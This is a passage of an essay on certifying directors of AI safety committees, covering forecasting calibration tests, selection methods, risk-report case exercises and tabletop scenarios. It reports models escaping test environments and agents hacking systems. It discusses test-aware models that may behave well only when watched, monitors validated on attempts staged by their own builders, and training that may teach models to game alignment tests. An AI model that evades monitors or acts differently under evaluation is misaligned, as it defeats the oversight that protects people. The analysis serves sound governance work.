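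A certifier could instead test candidates only on agreed facts, such as the statistics of failed tests. This is the cheapest of the four remedies and the easiest to defend in court, but it leaves out the unsettled cases, which are the hardest part of the job. The choice of facts can also still introduce bias. A syllabus of true statements about models that escaped their test environments would give candidates a different idea of what AI safety is about than a syllabus of true statements about people whom the police arrested after a face-recognition error.

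Of these remedies, marking candidates on their reasoning seems the most useful. A mixed panel would write the questions, and agreed facts would account for perhaps half the marks. Asking candidates to state an opposing view would suit an interview better than a written exam.

### Should every view count equally?

All four remedies invite the objection that neutrality is a mistake when one view has much better support than another. Journalists learned this from covering climate change, when their attempts to be fair misled readers. In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that just over half of a sample of articles in leading American newspapers had given roughly equal attention to human and purely natural explanations of global warming, long after most climate scientists had accepted that humans were contributing.

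The objection is right about claims that evidence can already settle. If such a claim is false, it should be marked wrong even if it has supporters. A candidate should lose marks for writing that a model cannot reach the internet from a test environment its developer calls isolated, because models have done so. A candidate should also lose marks for writing that AI researchers agree extinction is likely, because the surveys contradict this.

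The comparison with climate science is much less convincing when applied to the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Climate scientists had measurements and tested theories, whereas no camp in AI has a record of correctly predicting catastrophes. A certifier that stays neutral on this point is reporting that the evidence is weak on all sides.

That could change for parts of the dispute. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts did. This finding weakens any argument for calm that depends on slow progress in capabilities. It weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much less, because theirs depends mainly on how slowly institutions adopt AI. It also doesn't show that more capable systems will pursue dangerous goals.

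Somebody still has to decide when a view has lost its support, and that person will have a side in the dispute or friends who do. The certifier could at least publish its reasons and let outsiders challenge them before it changes an answer key. Until the key changes, candidates who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or at 50% should both be able to pass, but only if they can name a result that would change their estimate.

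## Do forecasting records and calibration tests show good judgment about AI?

A certifier could collect many small predictions about AI from each candidate, wait for the outcomes and calculate a score. Some of these predictions can be checked every month, but nobody can yet check an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Psychologists have scored predictions about politics and economics this way for decades. The method works best for events that happen fairly often, so it is less suited to testing judgment about the very rare events that a safety committee mainly exists to prevent.

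### Scoring a forecaster

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated director gives many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a weather forecaster could say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but rainy and dry days would get the same forecast, so nobody could use it to decide when to take an umbrella.

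The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures both. For each event, p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference over N events:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect Brier score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose a forecaster says 80% for each of ten events, and eight of them happen. The score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, and someone who said 100% for all ten would get 0.20. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but didn't distinguish the eight events that happened from the two that didn't. A forecaster who said 95% for those eight and 20% for the other two would score 0.01.

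Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But scores are comparable only when people answer equally hard questions. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, contrasts asking in mid-October whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with asking whether Vladimir Putin will be Russia's president at the end of 2030. Almost anyone would score well on the Scotland question.

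### What Tetlock's tournaments found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics in the 1980s. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, found that specialists did barely better than random guessing, in Harford's summary. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. This should concern any board that recruits its safety directors from a single school of thought.

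Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which entered a contest that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast world events, and each year the project called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". If their success had been pure luck, only about 2% of these superforecasters would have reached the top group again the next year. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of them did so.

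They also report that about an hour of training in probability made people roughly 10% more accurate over the following year, and that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. Volunteers could choose which questions to answer, so the true effects may be smaller, but an hour of training would be worthwhile even at half the benefit. Harford notes that Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that forecasting tournaments tend to reduce political polarisation, so taking part may also help a divided committee.

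### Forecasts about AI since 2022

A good record of forecasting elections and wars does not guarantee a good record on AI. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants still disagreed widely about whether AI would cause human extinction.

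The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts on 38 questions with the answers, which were known by 2025. This table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
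| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these had been four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score would have been about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Answering 50% to each would have scored 0.25. However, all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test of skill than to four separate ones.

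Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters could not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. A safety committee could do the same by having each member write down a probability before the discussion starts, then taking the median.

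Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, which is the most important result for a certifier. The most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the rest. This result is based on only three years of outcomes, and the next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. For now, a good score gives a board no reason to prefer one camp's estimate of the risk of catastrophe to the other's.

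The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that began in 2025, has produced similar surprises. Experts forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when one round of the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with that round still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

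Panellists have changed their minds only slightly since 2025. On a ten-point scale of technologies' importance, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8, superforecasters raised their average expectation for AI in 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' larger change is encouraging if willingness to update is part of good judgment.

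Todd, a member of the panel, scored several groups' forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they were already at $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

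Leaders of AI companies did best by Todd's reckoning and were only slightly too optimistic. A board that chose its safety directors by this record would therefore end up with the people it was supposed to oversee. The forecasts also covered a single period of fast progress, in which anyone who habitually expects fast progress would score well. Even so, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their "AI 2027" scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

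### The problem with rare events

Suppose that one forecaster gives a certain kind of disaster a 1% chance each time, another gives it 0.1%, and the first is right. Each disaster is evidence for the first forecaster by 10 to 1 (0.01/0.001). Each time nothing happens, the evidence shifts towards the second, but only by a factor of about 1.009 (0.999/0.99). Since odds multiply, it is easier to add their logarithms. The average gain for the correct forecaster per question is

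0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.02303 − 0.00896 = 0.01407

It takes about 210 independent questions with known answers before the evidence is expected to favour the correct forecaster by 20 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log odds of ln 20 ≈ 2.996, and each question adds 0.01407 on average, so the number needed is 2.996 / 0.01407 ≈ 213.

Even 210 questions might not be enough. There is about a 12% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the evidence would favour the wrong forecaster by nearly 7 to 1. Two disasters would favour the right forecaster by only about 15 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take at least three disasters, and there is about a 35% chance of that many.

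There is no such series for AI catastrophes. If each of the six companies in the White House accord counted as one question a year, collecting 210 answers would take 35 years, with about two catastrophes expected in that time. The answers would not be independent either, because the companies use similar methods and a disaster at one would change how the others behaved. Actuaries have methods for sparse data, but those methods can't make up for having six companies instead of hundreds.

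The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.1%. If the true chance is 1%, their expected scores are 0.0099 and about 0.00998. The difference is less than 1%, although the first forecaster expects ten times as many disasters. A certifier interested in small probabilities should use a logarithmic score instead, because it penalizes forecasters much more heavily when something they called nearly impossible happens. The certifier would still lack the outcomes needed to score the forecasts.

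Forecasters could practise on smaller harms, which are more frequent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked about a smaller-scale AI harm event as well as a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Directors could forecast how many developers will report next year that a model got out of its test environment. But someone who is good at predicting minor incidents may be bad at judging which of them could have become a disaster.

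Distant events are also a problem, even when they aren't rare. *Forecasters what do they know*, a post on a forecasting forum, argues that people have less incentive to forecast long-range questions well because any reward is so far away. A director who estimates the risk for 2050 will probably have left the board before anyone can check the estimate.

### When a director can ask a machine

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, on a scale where zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a latest score of −0.26. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time. Four of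 the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

In spring, the professional and bot teams answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Metaculus warns that a gap too small to measure does not mean the teams are equally good.

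People and machines also compete in the Metaculus Cup. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and the news agency AFP reported that another AI came second. Results in such a contest depend partly on luck. The leaderboard in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows people in second and third place on 20 August.

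ForecastBench, another comparison, uses an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9 (equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097) and the best AI system's as 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that the statistical adjustment for this difference becomes less reliable over time.

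A director could therefore use AI to get a forecast as good as a superforecaster's without any personal skill. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that getting one previously usually meant hiring a team for thousands of dollars and waiting weeks. If candidates may use AI in a test, a high score mainly shows that they copied its forecasts, but if they may not, the score measures a skill they could now buy.

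Few forecasters improve on a good estimate they are given, so directors may struggle to improve on an AI's answer. In ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters, including AI systems and the superforecasters' median. Of those with enough results to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, but Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions.

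A personal score still has some value, because directors have to make judgments that nobody turns into a forecasting question. When a head of security says in a meeting that a breach is "very unlikely", each director forms an impression of the risk within seconds, and a poorly calibrated director will form a misleading one.

The committee also needs conditional forecasts, such as how much the chance of serious misuse would fall if the company delayed a release by three months. According to Alexander, nobody yet knows how well AI answers conditional questions. People's answers are also hard to score, because the company will either delay or not, and nobody will see the result of the other choice. The director contributes to these forecasts by choosing the question, noticing what information the AI lacks and explaining which fact would change the answer.

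### A calibration test for directors

A test of forecasting skill can be fairly short. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter Telling the Future by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, it takes about 100 questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and the project needed nine months to do so. Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute have since developed a one-hour alternative that, according to the post, explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. It combines real forecasting questions with reasoning tasks, such as updating a probability after new evidence, but examiners must still wait a month or more for the outcomes of the real questions.

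Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test, so a pass mark at that level would fail the other third. According to the newsletter, an earlier version of the test was better at identifying the worst forecasters than at identifying the best. A directors' test should therefore screen out people who judge probabilities poorly, rather than rank the rest.

Such a test might take two days at a test centre. On the first, candidates would do the reasoning tasks and then estimate forty quantities they don't know exactly, such as the number of passengers who used Heathrow Airport in 2019. For each, they would give a range they are 95% sure contains the true figure. A perfectly calibrated candidate would miss about two. If the examiner failed anyone with seven or more misses, about 1 in 300 perfectly calibrated candidates would fail, compared with about 90% of candidates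 whose ranges were right only 75% of the time. Overconfidence on this scale is common. In an early experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, about 40% of the ranges that people were 98% sure of missed the true figure.

On the second day, candidates would give probabilities for 100 events due within three months, at about four minutes each. Perhaps a third of the questions would be about AI, including incidents, regulation and new results. With a larger share, one wrong assumption about the pace of progress could spoil several forecasts at once, as happened in 2022. To pass, a candidate would have to beat a simple formula that assumes things will carry on as they are. This standard is demanding, so the certifier should first try the questions on experienced forecasters.

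With thirty candidates, the test would cost $1,500 per person, well under half the price of the NACD certificate course. That includes $30,000 for the 100 questions, assuming each takes three hours to write and check at $100 an hour, and $15,000 for supervision, marking and appeals. The certifier would need new questions for every sitting because candidates could look up the answers to old ones.

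Candidates could still game the test in several ways:

- Vague answers can look well calibrated. A range from zero to a trillion never misses, so examiners should also mark how narrow the ranges are.
- Candidates could copy a market price or an AI system's forecast. Supervision and a fixed set of reading material would prevent most of this.
- If only the top scorer got the board seat, exaggeration could pay. Someone who thought each of ten events was 80% likely would expect a worse score from saying 100%, but would have about an 11% chance of a perfect one (0.8¹⁰). A fixed pass mark reduces this temptation.
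- Some candidates could make their own predictions come true. A director who forecasts that a company will release a model by June may be able to vote for it, so the test should leave out events at any candidate's company.

A pass would certify that, on a given date, the holder was not badly overconfident and could forecast ordinary events over a few months at least as well as a simple formula. It would not certify the holder's estimate of catastrophic risk, ability to read evaluations or courage to delay a release. A fail would arguably be more informative. If a candidate is right only 75% of the time when claiming to be 95% sure, colleagues should know that before hearing from the candidate that a safeguard will almost certainly hold.

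Directors could build a more relevant record once they sit on a committee. Before each release, every member would privately write down the probability of events such as outside testers getting past the model's safeguards within 90 days. With five such questions per release and six releases a year, each director would have 100 scored forecasts in a little over three years. The company secretary could send the sealed forecasts straight to the certifier, so that nobody felt pressure to predict what the chief executive hoped for.

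## Can interviews, case exercises and simulations measure judgment?

A certifier could also watch candidates do parts of the job, such as reading a risk report, questioning a manager or deciding whether to resume a training run. Employers have used interviews and exercises like these for decades. Evidence from psychologists suggests that methods closely resembling the job predict performance better than a general conversation or years of experience, though the studies mostly cover ordinary employees rather than directors.

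### What predicts performance in ordinary jobs

In 2022, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of studies that compared people's scores on a selection method with their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the results with the estimates Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998.

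In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same planned questions and interviewers mark the answers on a fixed scale, whereas an unstructured interview is a free conversation. In a work sample, candidates do part of the real job. A situational judgment test describes a problem at work and asks candidates to choose among responses. An assessment centre is a set of exercises, often lasting a day, in which trained assessors watch each candidate.

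| Method | 1998 correlation | 2022 correlation | Level that about nine settings in ten should exceed | Chance that the better scorer of two is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 59% |
| Situational judgment test | — | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.13 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
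| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

The last column converts the 2022 correlations into the chance of picking the better performer of two people, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves. Choosing the person with the higher structured interview score would be right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Structured interview scores account for about 18% of the variance in performance (0.42² ≈ 0.18).

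A board that picks a director after reading a CV and having lunch with the candidate is relying on the two weakest methods in the table. The figure for experience covers only its length, so what someone did in those years may still matter. But it suggests that a standard requiring "at least ten years in technology" would achieve very little.

### The dispute over the corrections

Researchers want to know the correlation between interview scores and job performance among all applicants, but they can usually measure performance only among those hired. If the correlation among applicants is 0.42 and an employer hires everyone who scores in the top half, the correlation among those hired would be only about 0.27, because the low scorers are missing. Psychologists call this range restriction and adjust their figures upwards to allow for it.

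Sackett and colleagues think earlier researchers adjusted their results far too much. About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job and whose employers had chosen them by some other method. That method would have screened out few people who would score low on the new test, but researchers still applied a large correction they had derived from studies of applicants.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged this reasoning and identified conditions in which range restriction matters among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues accept that it can, but they calculate that the employer's old hiring method would have to correlate above 0.70 with the new test and that the employer must have hired no more than one applicant in ten. They consider it implausible that the typical study meets both conditions.

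The dispute matters less to a certifier than to psychologists, because structured interviews and work samples rank near the top of both lists and years of experience ranks near the bottom.

A second correction allows for inconsistent ratings of performance. Sackett and colleagues first assumed that these ratings had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 is perfect consistency. They then learned that the figure for managers is about 0.46. Employers use assessment centres mainly for managers, and the correction divides by the square root of the reliability, so the estimate for assessment centres rose from 0.29 to 0.33.

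### From employees to directors

Nobody supervises a director the way a manager supervises an engineer. A chief executive asked to rate the members of a safety committee might give the best marks to those who cause the least trouble. The correlations above are therefore a reason to try some formats before others, but they can't be used to estimate how accurate a test for directors would be.

A method's design also matters a great deal. The validity of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so a badly designed one may be no better than an informal conversation. Sackett and colleagues mention an older analysis in which assessment centres predicted performance better when psychologists and managers assessed candidates together than when either group did so alone. A certifier could copy this by pairing someone who evaluates AI models with someone trained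 to assess people.

Sackett and colleagues also distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest for a short time, from typical performance over a long period. An exercise measures something close to maximum performance. A candidate who reads twelve pages very well while two assessors watch may skim a much longer report the night before a meeting, and no exam would reveal that.

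### A report with the right conclusion and weak support

Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 would make a good case for a work sample. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic had rated the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions "very low" in February, but raised the rating to "low" in this report because its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

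Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its misalignment rating with eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. The report rates the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

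Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the evaluation group METR, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested.

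Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

An argument based on a model's limited capabilities stops working when capabilities grow. A board committee that remembered only the word "low" might apply it to the next model, even though the main reason for it may no longer hold.

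METR had found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence in May. METR (2026) agreed with an earlier Anthropic report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It thought the report's own evidence did not establish this. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An error like that would be a good one to plant in a case exercise.

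### A case exercise for one candidate

METR's reviews are public, so an examiner would have to change the company, the models and the numbers. In this invented version, the candidate has 90 minutes with a twelve-page excerpt from a developer's risk report. The first page reads:

> We judge the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned behaviour in Model K to be low, for three reasons. First, Model K is unlikely to be able to do serious harm unnoticed. It completed only 2 of 60 long tasks in which it had to hide what it was doing. Second, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Our alignment tests found none, and we trained Model K in much the same way as earlier models that have behaved well. Third, our monitoring would probably catch any misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 47 of 50 attempts that our staff staged. The same training methods and monitoring will apply to Model L, which is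 more capable. We ask the committee to approve both models for use throughout the company.

According to an appendix on page nine, the team that built the monitor also wrote the 50 staged attempts, and in 11 of 80 alignment tests Model K wrote in its notes that it might be in a test.

The candidate answers three questions. Where is this argument weakest? What missing evidence would you ask for, up to three items, and how would each item change your advice? What should the committee decide about each model? The three-item limit stops candidates from earning marks by asking for everything.

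A strong candidate would notice that the case for Model K depends mostly on step 1. Steps 2 and 3 look solid but have little support, because a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them, and the monitor's builders may have staged the kinds of attempt they designed it to catch. The argument is weakest after the numbered steps, where the developer extends the conclusion to Model L. Model L is more capable, so step 1 may not hold for it, and the argument would then depend on steps 2 and 3.

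Such a candidate might ask for Model L's results on the 60 concealment tasks, new attempts by outsiders to get past the monitor, and the full record of the three attempts that succeeded. The obvious decision is to approve Model K, perhaps with limits on its access, and to postpone Model L until those results arrive. A candidate could also get full marks for postponing both by arguing that 11 tests out of 80 are too many to ignore.

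| | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks | 3 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest step | Finds no flaw, or objects to everything equally | Finds a real but minor flaw, such as the small number of tests | Sees that the case depends mainly on limited capabilities | Also explains why it fails for Model L |
| Missing evidence | Asks for nothing, or only for "more testing" | Asks for something relevant without saying why | Explains how the answer would change the advice | Also says who should supply it and what to do if it never comes |
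| Decision | Makes none | Makes one that does not follow from the analysis | Makes one that follows from the analysis | Also says what result would reverse it |

A certifier might first try the case on experienced evaluators and on directors with no background in AI. If the evaluators scored no higher than the directors, the case would need rewriting. Otherwise, the certifier might set the pass mark at six out of nine, with at least one mark in every row.

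As with planted errors, some cases should have no serious flaw, and these can be modeled on a real review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly. In the version of the exercise without a serious flaw, the developer would ask for approval of Model K alone, outsiders would have staged the attempts, and a candidate who refused without a good reason would lose marks.

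Even the best marking scheme for these assessments would be open to challenge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more capable systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught models to game them. Experts can also accept a conclusion and still dispute a key judgment behind it. In METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, while Anthropic believed they had not. The examiner should therefore publish the reasons for each mark and accept any decision that a candidate defends well.

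### Measuring whether the assessors agree

Two assessors should mark each script separately, without knowing whose it is, before they compare marks. If they differ by more than one mark in any row, a third assessor marks the script too.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of candidates on whom both reach the same result, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, removes the part expected by chance. Suppose that out of 30 candidates, both assessors pass 14 and both fail 10. Each passes 3 whom the other fails. They agree on 24 candidates, or 80%. Each passes 17 of the 30, so two assessors who handed out that many passes at random would agree about 51% of the time:

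(17/30)² + (13/30)² ≈ 0.51

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

(0.80 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The assessors' agreement is a bit more than halfway between the two, which is too low for a decision about someone's career unless a third assessor settles disputed cases. With only 30 candidates, the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The certifier could narrow this range cheaply by having the assessors mark a hundred practice scripts from volunteers. For the marks in each row, a weighted kappa would penalise a three-mark gap more than a one-mark gap.

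### An argument with the chief executive

A written answer cannot show whether a candidate would hold to it in a meeting. After the case, each candidate could therefore spend 20 minutes with an assessor playing the chief executive, who wants both models approved that day.

The assessor follows a script so that every candidate faces the same pressure. The chief executive first points out that a competitor will launch on Thursday, and then that the head of research will resign if the committee delays. Neither fact makes Model L safer. The third argument contains real evidence. Outsiders have just made 200 new attempts to get past the monitor, and it caught 198. A good candidate should resist the first two arguments, but take the third seriously and ask which model the outsiders used. A candidate who never changes position would fail this part, as would one who gives in at once.

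The interview could end with two questions about the candidate's past, such as a time when they stopped something their employer wanted. Sackett and colleagues count "tell me about a time when" questions as a way to sample job behaviour. Combining methods should also help. Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common methods together, including structured interviews and tests of mental ability, would correlate at 0.61 with performance in ordinary jobs.

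### Tabletop exercises about AI

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which participants make decisions as a scenario unfolds. The best-documented one about AI is Intelligence Rising. According to the page *Intelligence Rising* from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, teams with conflicting objectives play through about a decade of AI development, and technologies advance along paths drawn from academic research. The design comes from the serious games that policymakers use for planning and, earlier, from military war games.

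*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. It reports that races between developers were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risk, and that corporate and national interests were hard to align. These findings describe how groups behaved in a world the designers had built. They don't show that anyone made better decisions afterwards, or that the players who did best had the best judgment.

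The AI Futures Project offers to run its own exercise on request. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, says the exercise has reached more than 200 people, including experts and policymakers. The project does not seem to have published an analysis of how participants played.

Governments have held exercises too. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a one-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025 for people from government, universities and business. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises at the research organisation RAND on how the US government should respond to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Participants who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive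 response. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought the government had. An assessor who scored that advice would partly be scoring the beliefs participants held before the exercise.

None of these exercises was for company boards, and nobody appears to have published one for the safety committee of a frontier developer. Many boards rehearse responding to cyberattacks on their own companies, so experienced directors would be familiar with the format.

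### OpenAI's pause as a scenario

OpenAI's training pause in autumn 2026 would suit such a committee. The company had already slowed some training in August because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and an upcoming model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards that followed, including training without live internet access and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

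An exercise could compress those twelve days into three hours. On day one, managers tell the committee that a model has reached the internet and that they have paused training. Participants must decide what to find out first, for example whether the model copied anything out. On day nine, 28 September in the real case, they receive new company guidelines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that day, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. In the exercise, managers supply a document with an unfinished section on the investigation. On day twelve, they ask to resume training.

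The marking scheme should not depend on the fact that OpenAI resumed on the twelfth day, because that is not evidence that resuming was right. The scenario should also use different names and details, because candidates may remember the news.

### Scoring one person in a group

This exercise needs no scores when it is used for training. Participants can try a bad idea without embarrassment, and an honest conversation afterwards may be the most useful part. When assessors are marking, participants will behave more carefully and perhaps speak more than they should.

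It is also hard to tell who contributed what in a group simulation, as it is with a committee's votes. The same quiet candidate may look weak in a talkative group but strong in a thoughtful one.

Private notes would help assessors separate each participant's judgment from the group's. Before each discussion, every participant would write down a decision, a reason and one question for the managers. Afterwards, they would write again and explain any change. Assessors could then credit the person who found a gap before anyone mentioned it, and could see whether someone changed their mind because of a new fact or because others disagreed. Playing several short rounds with different people would reduce the effect of the other participants on each person's result.

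A single-player game avoids the problem. The post *Rehearsing the Future* presents a prototype that uses AI for scoring. Its designers wonder whether one player can reproduce what makes group exercises powerful, and whether leaving the scoring to AI is responsible. Both doubts seem justified for certification, but a single-player game could still be good practice.

### Leaks, coaching and cost

A case loses most of its value once candidates know that the flaw is in the request about Model L. With about thirty candidates, the certifier could hold one sitting a year in one place, so that nobody could describe the case to others before they took it. It could then publish the case with marked answers, which would let outsiders challenge the marking and give future candidates good practice material. The certifier would need a new case every year.

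Coaching will probably raise scores. Sackett and colleagues note that study and practice can improve performance on work samples and knowledge tests more readily than they can change general mental ability or personality. This is mostly good for a safety committee, because a director who has worked through fifty flawed risk reports, perhaps written by an AI tutor, is likely to be better at reading the next one. Using a new case every year should make it less useful to memorise a script, such as always asking who staged the attempts.

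These methods are not cheap. If specialists spend 240 hours writing and testing three cases at $150 an hour, the cases would cost $36,000. If two assessors each spend three hours on every candidate at $200 an hour, assessing thirty candidates would cost another $36,000. A group exercise, with three assessors each spending five hours on each of six groups at the same rate, would add $18,000. The total is $90,000, or $3,000 per candidate, which is less than the lowest price of the NACD certificate course.

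### Bias and reluctant candidates

Assessors can mark a written exam without knowing who wrote it, but they will recognise a famous general or a Nobel laureate in an interview. They may mistake fame or fluency for judgment, or be stricter with someone from a rival developer. Fixed questions and separate marks help, and so would a rule that assessors have no ties to the candidate's company.

A certifier should also check its results for gaps between groups. In American data that Sackett and colleagues compiled, the average gap between white and Black people's scores was 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews. A certifier that relied on the written case alone might therefore exclude more Black candidates than one that also gave weight to the interview. A certifier with thirty candidates a year would need several years of results to detect any but the largest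 gaps.

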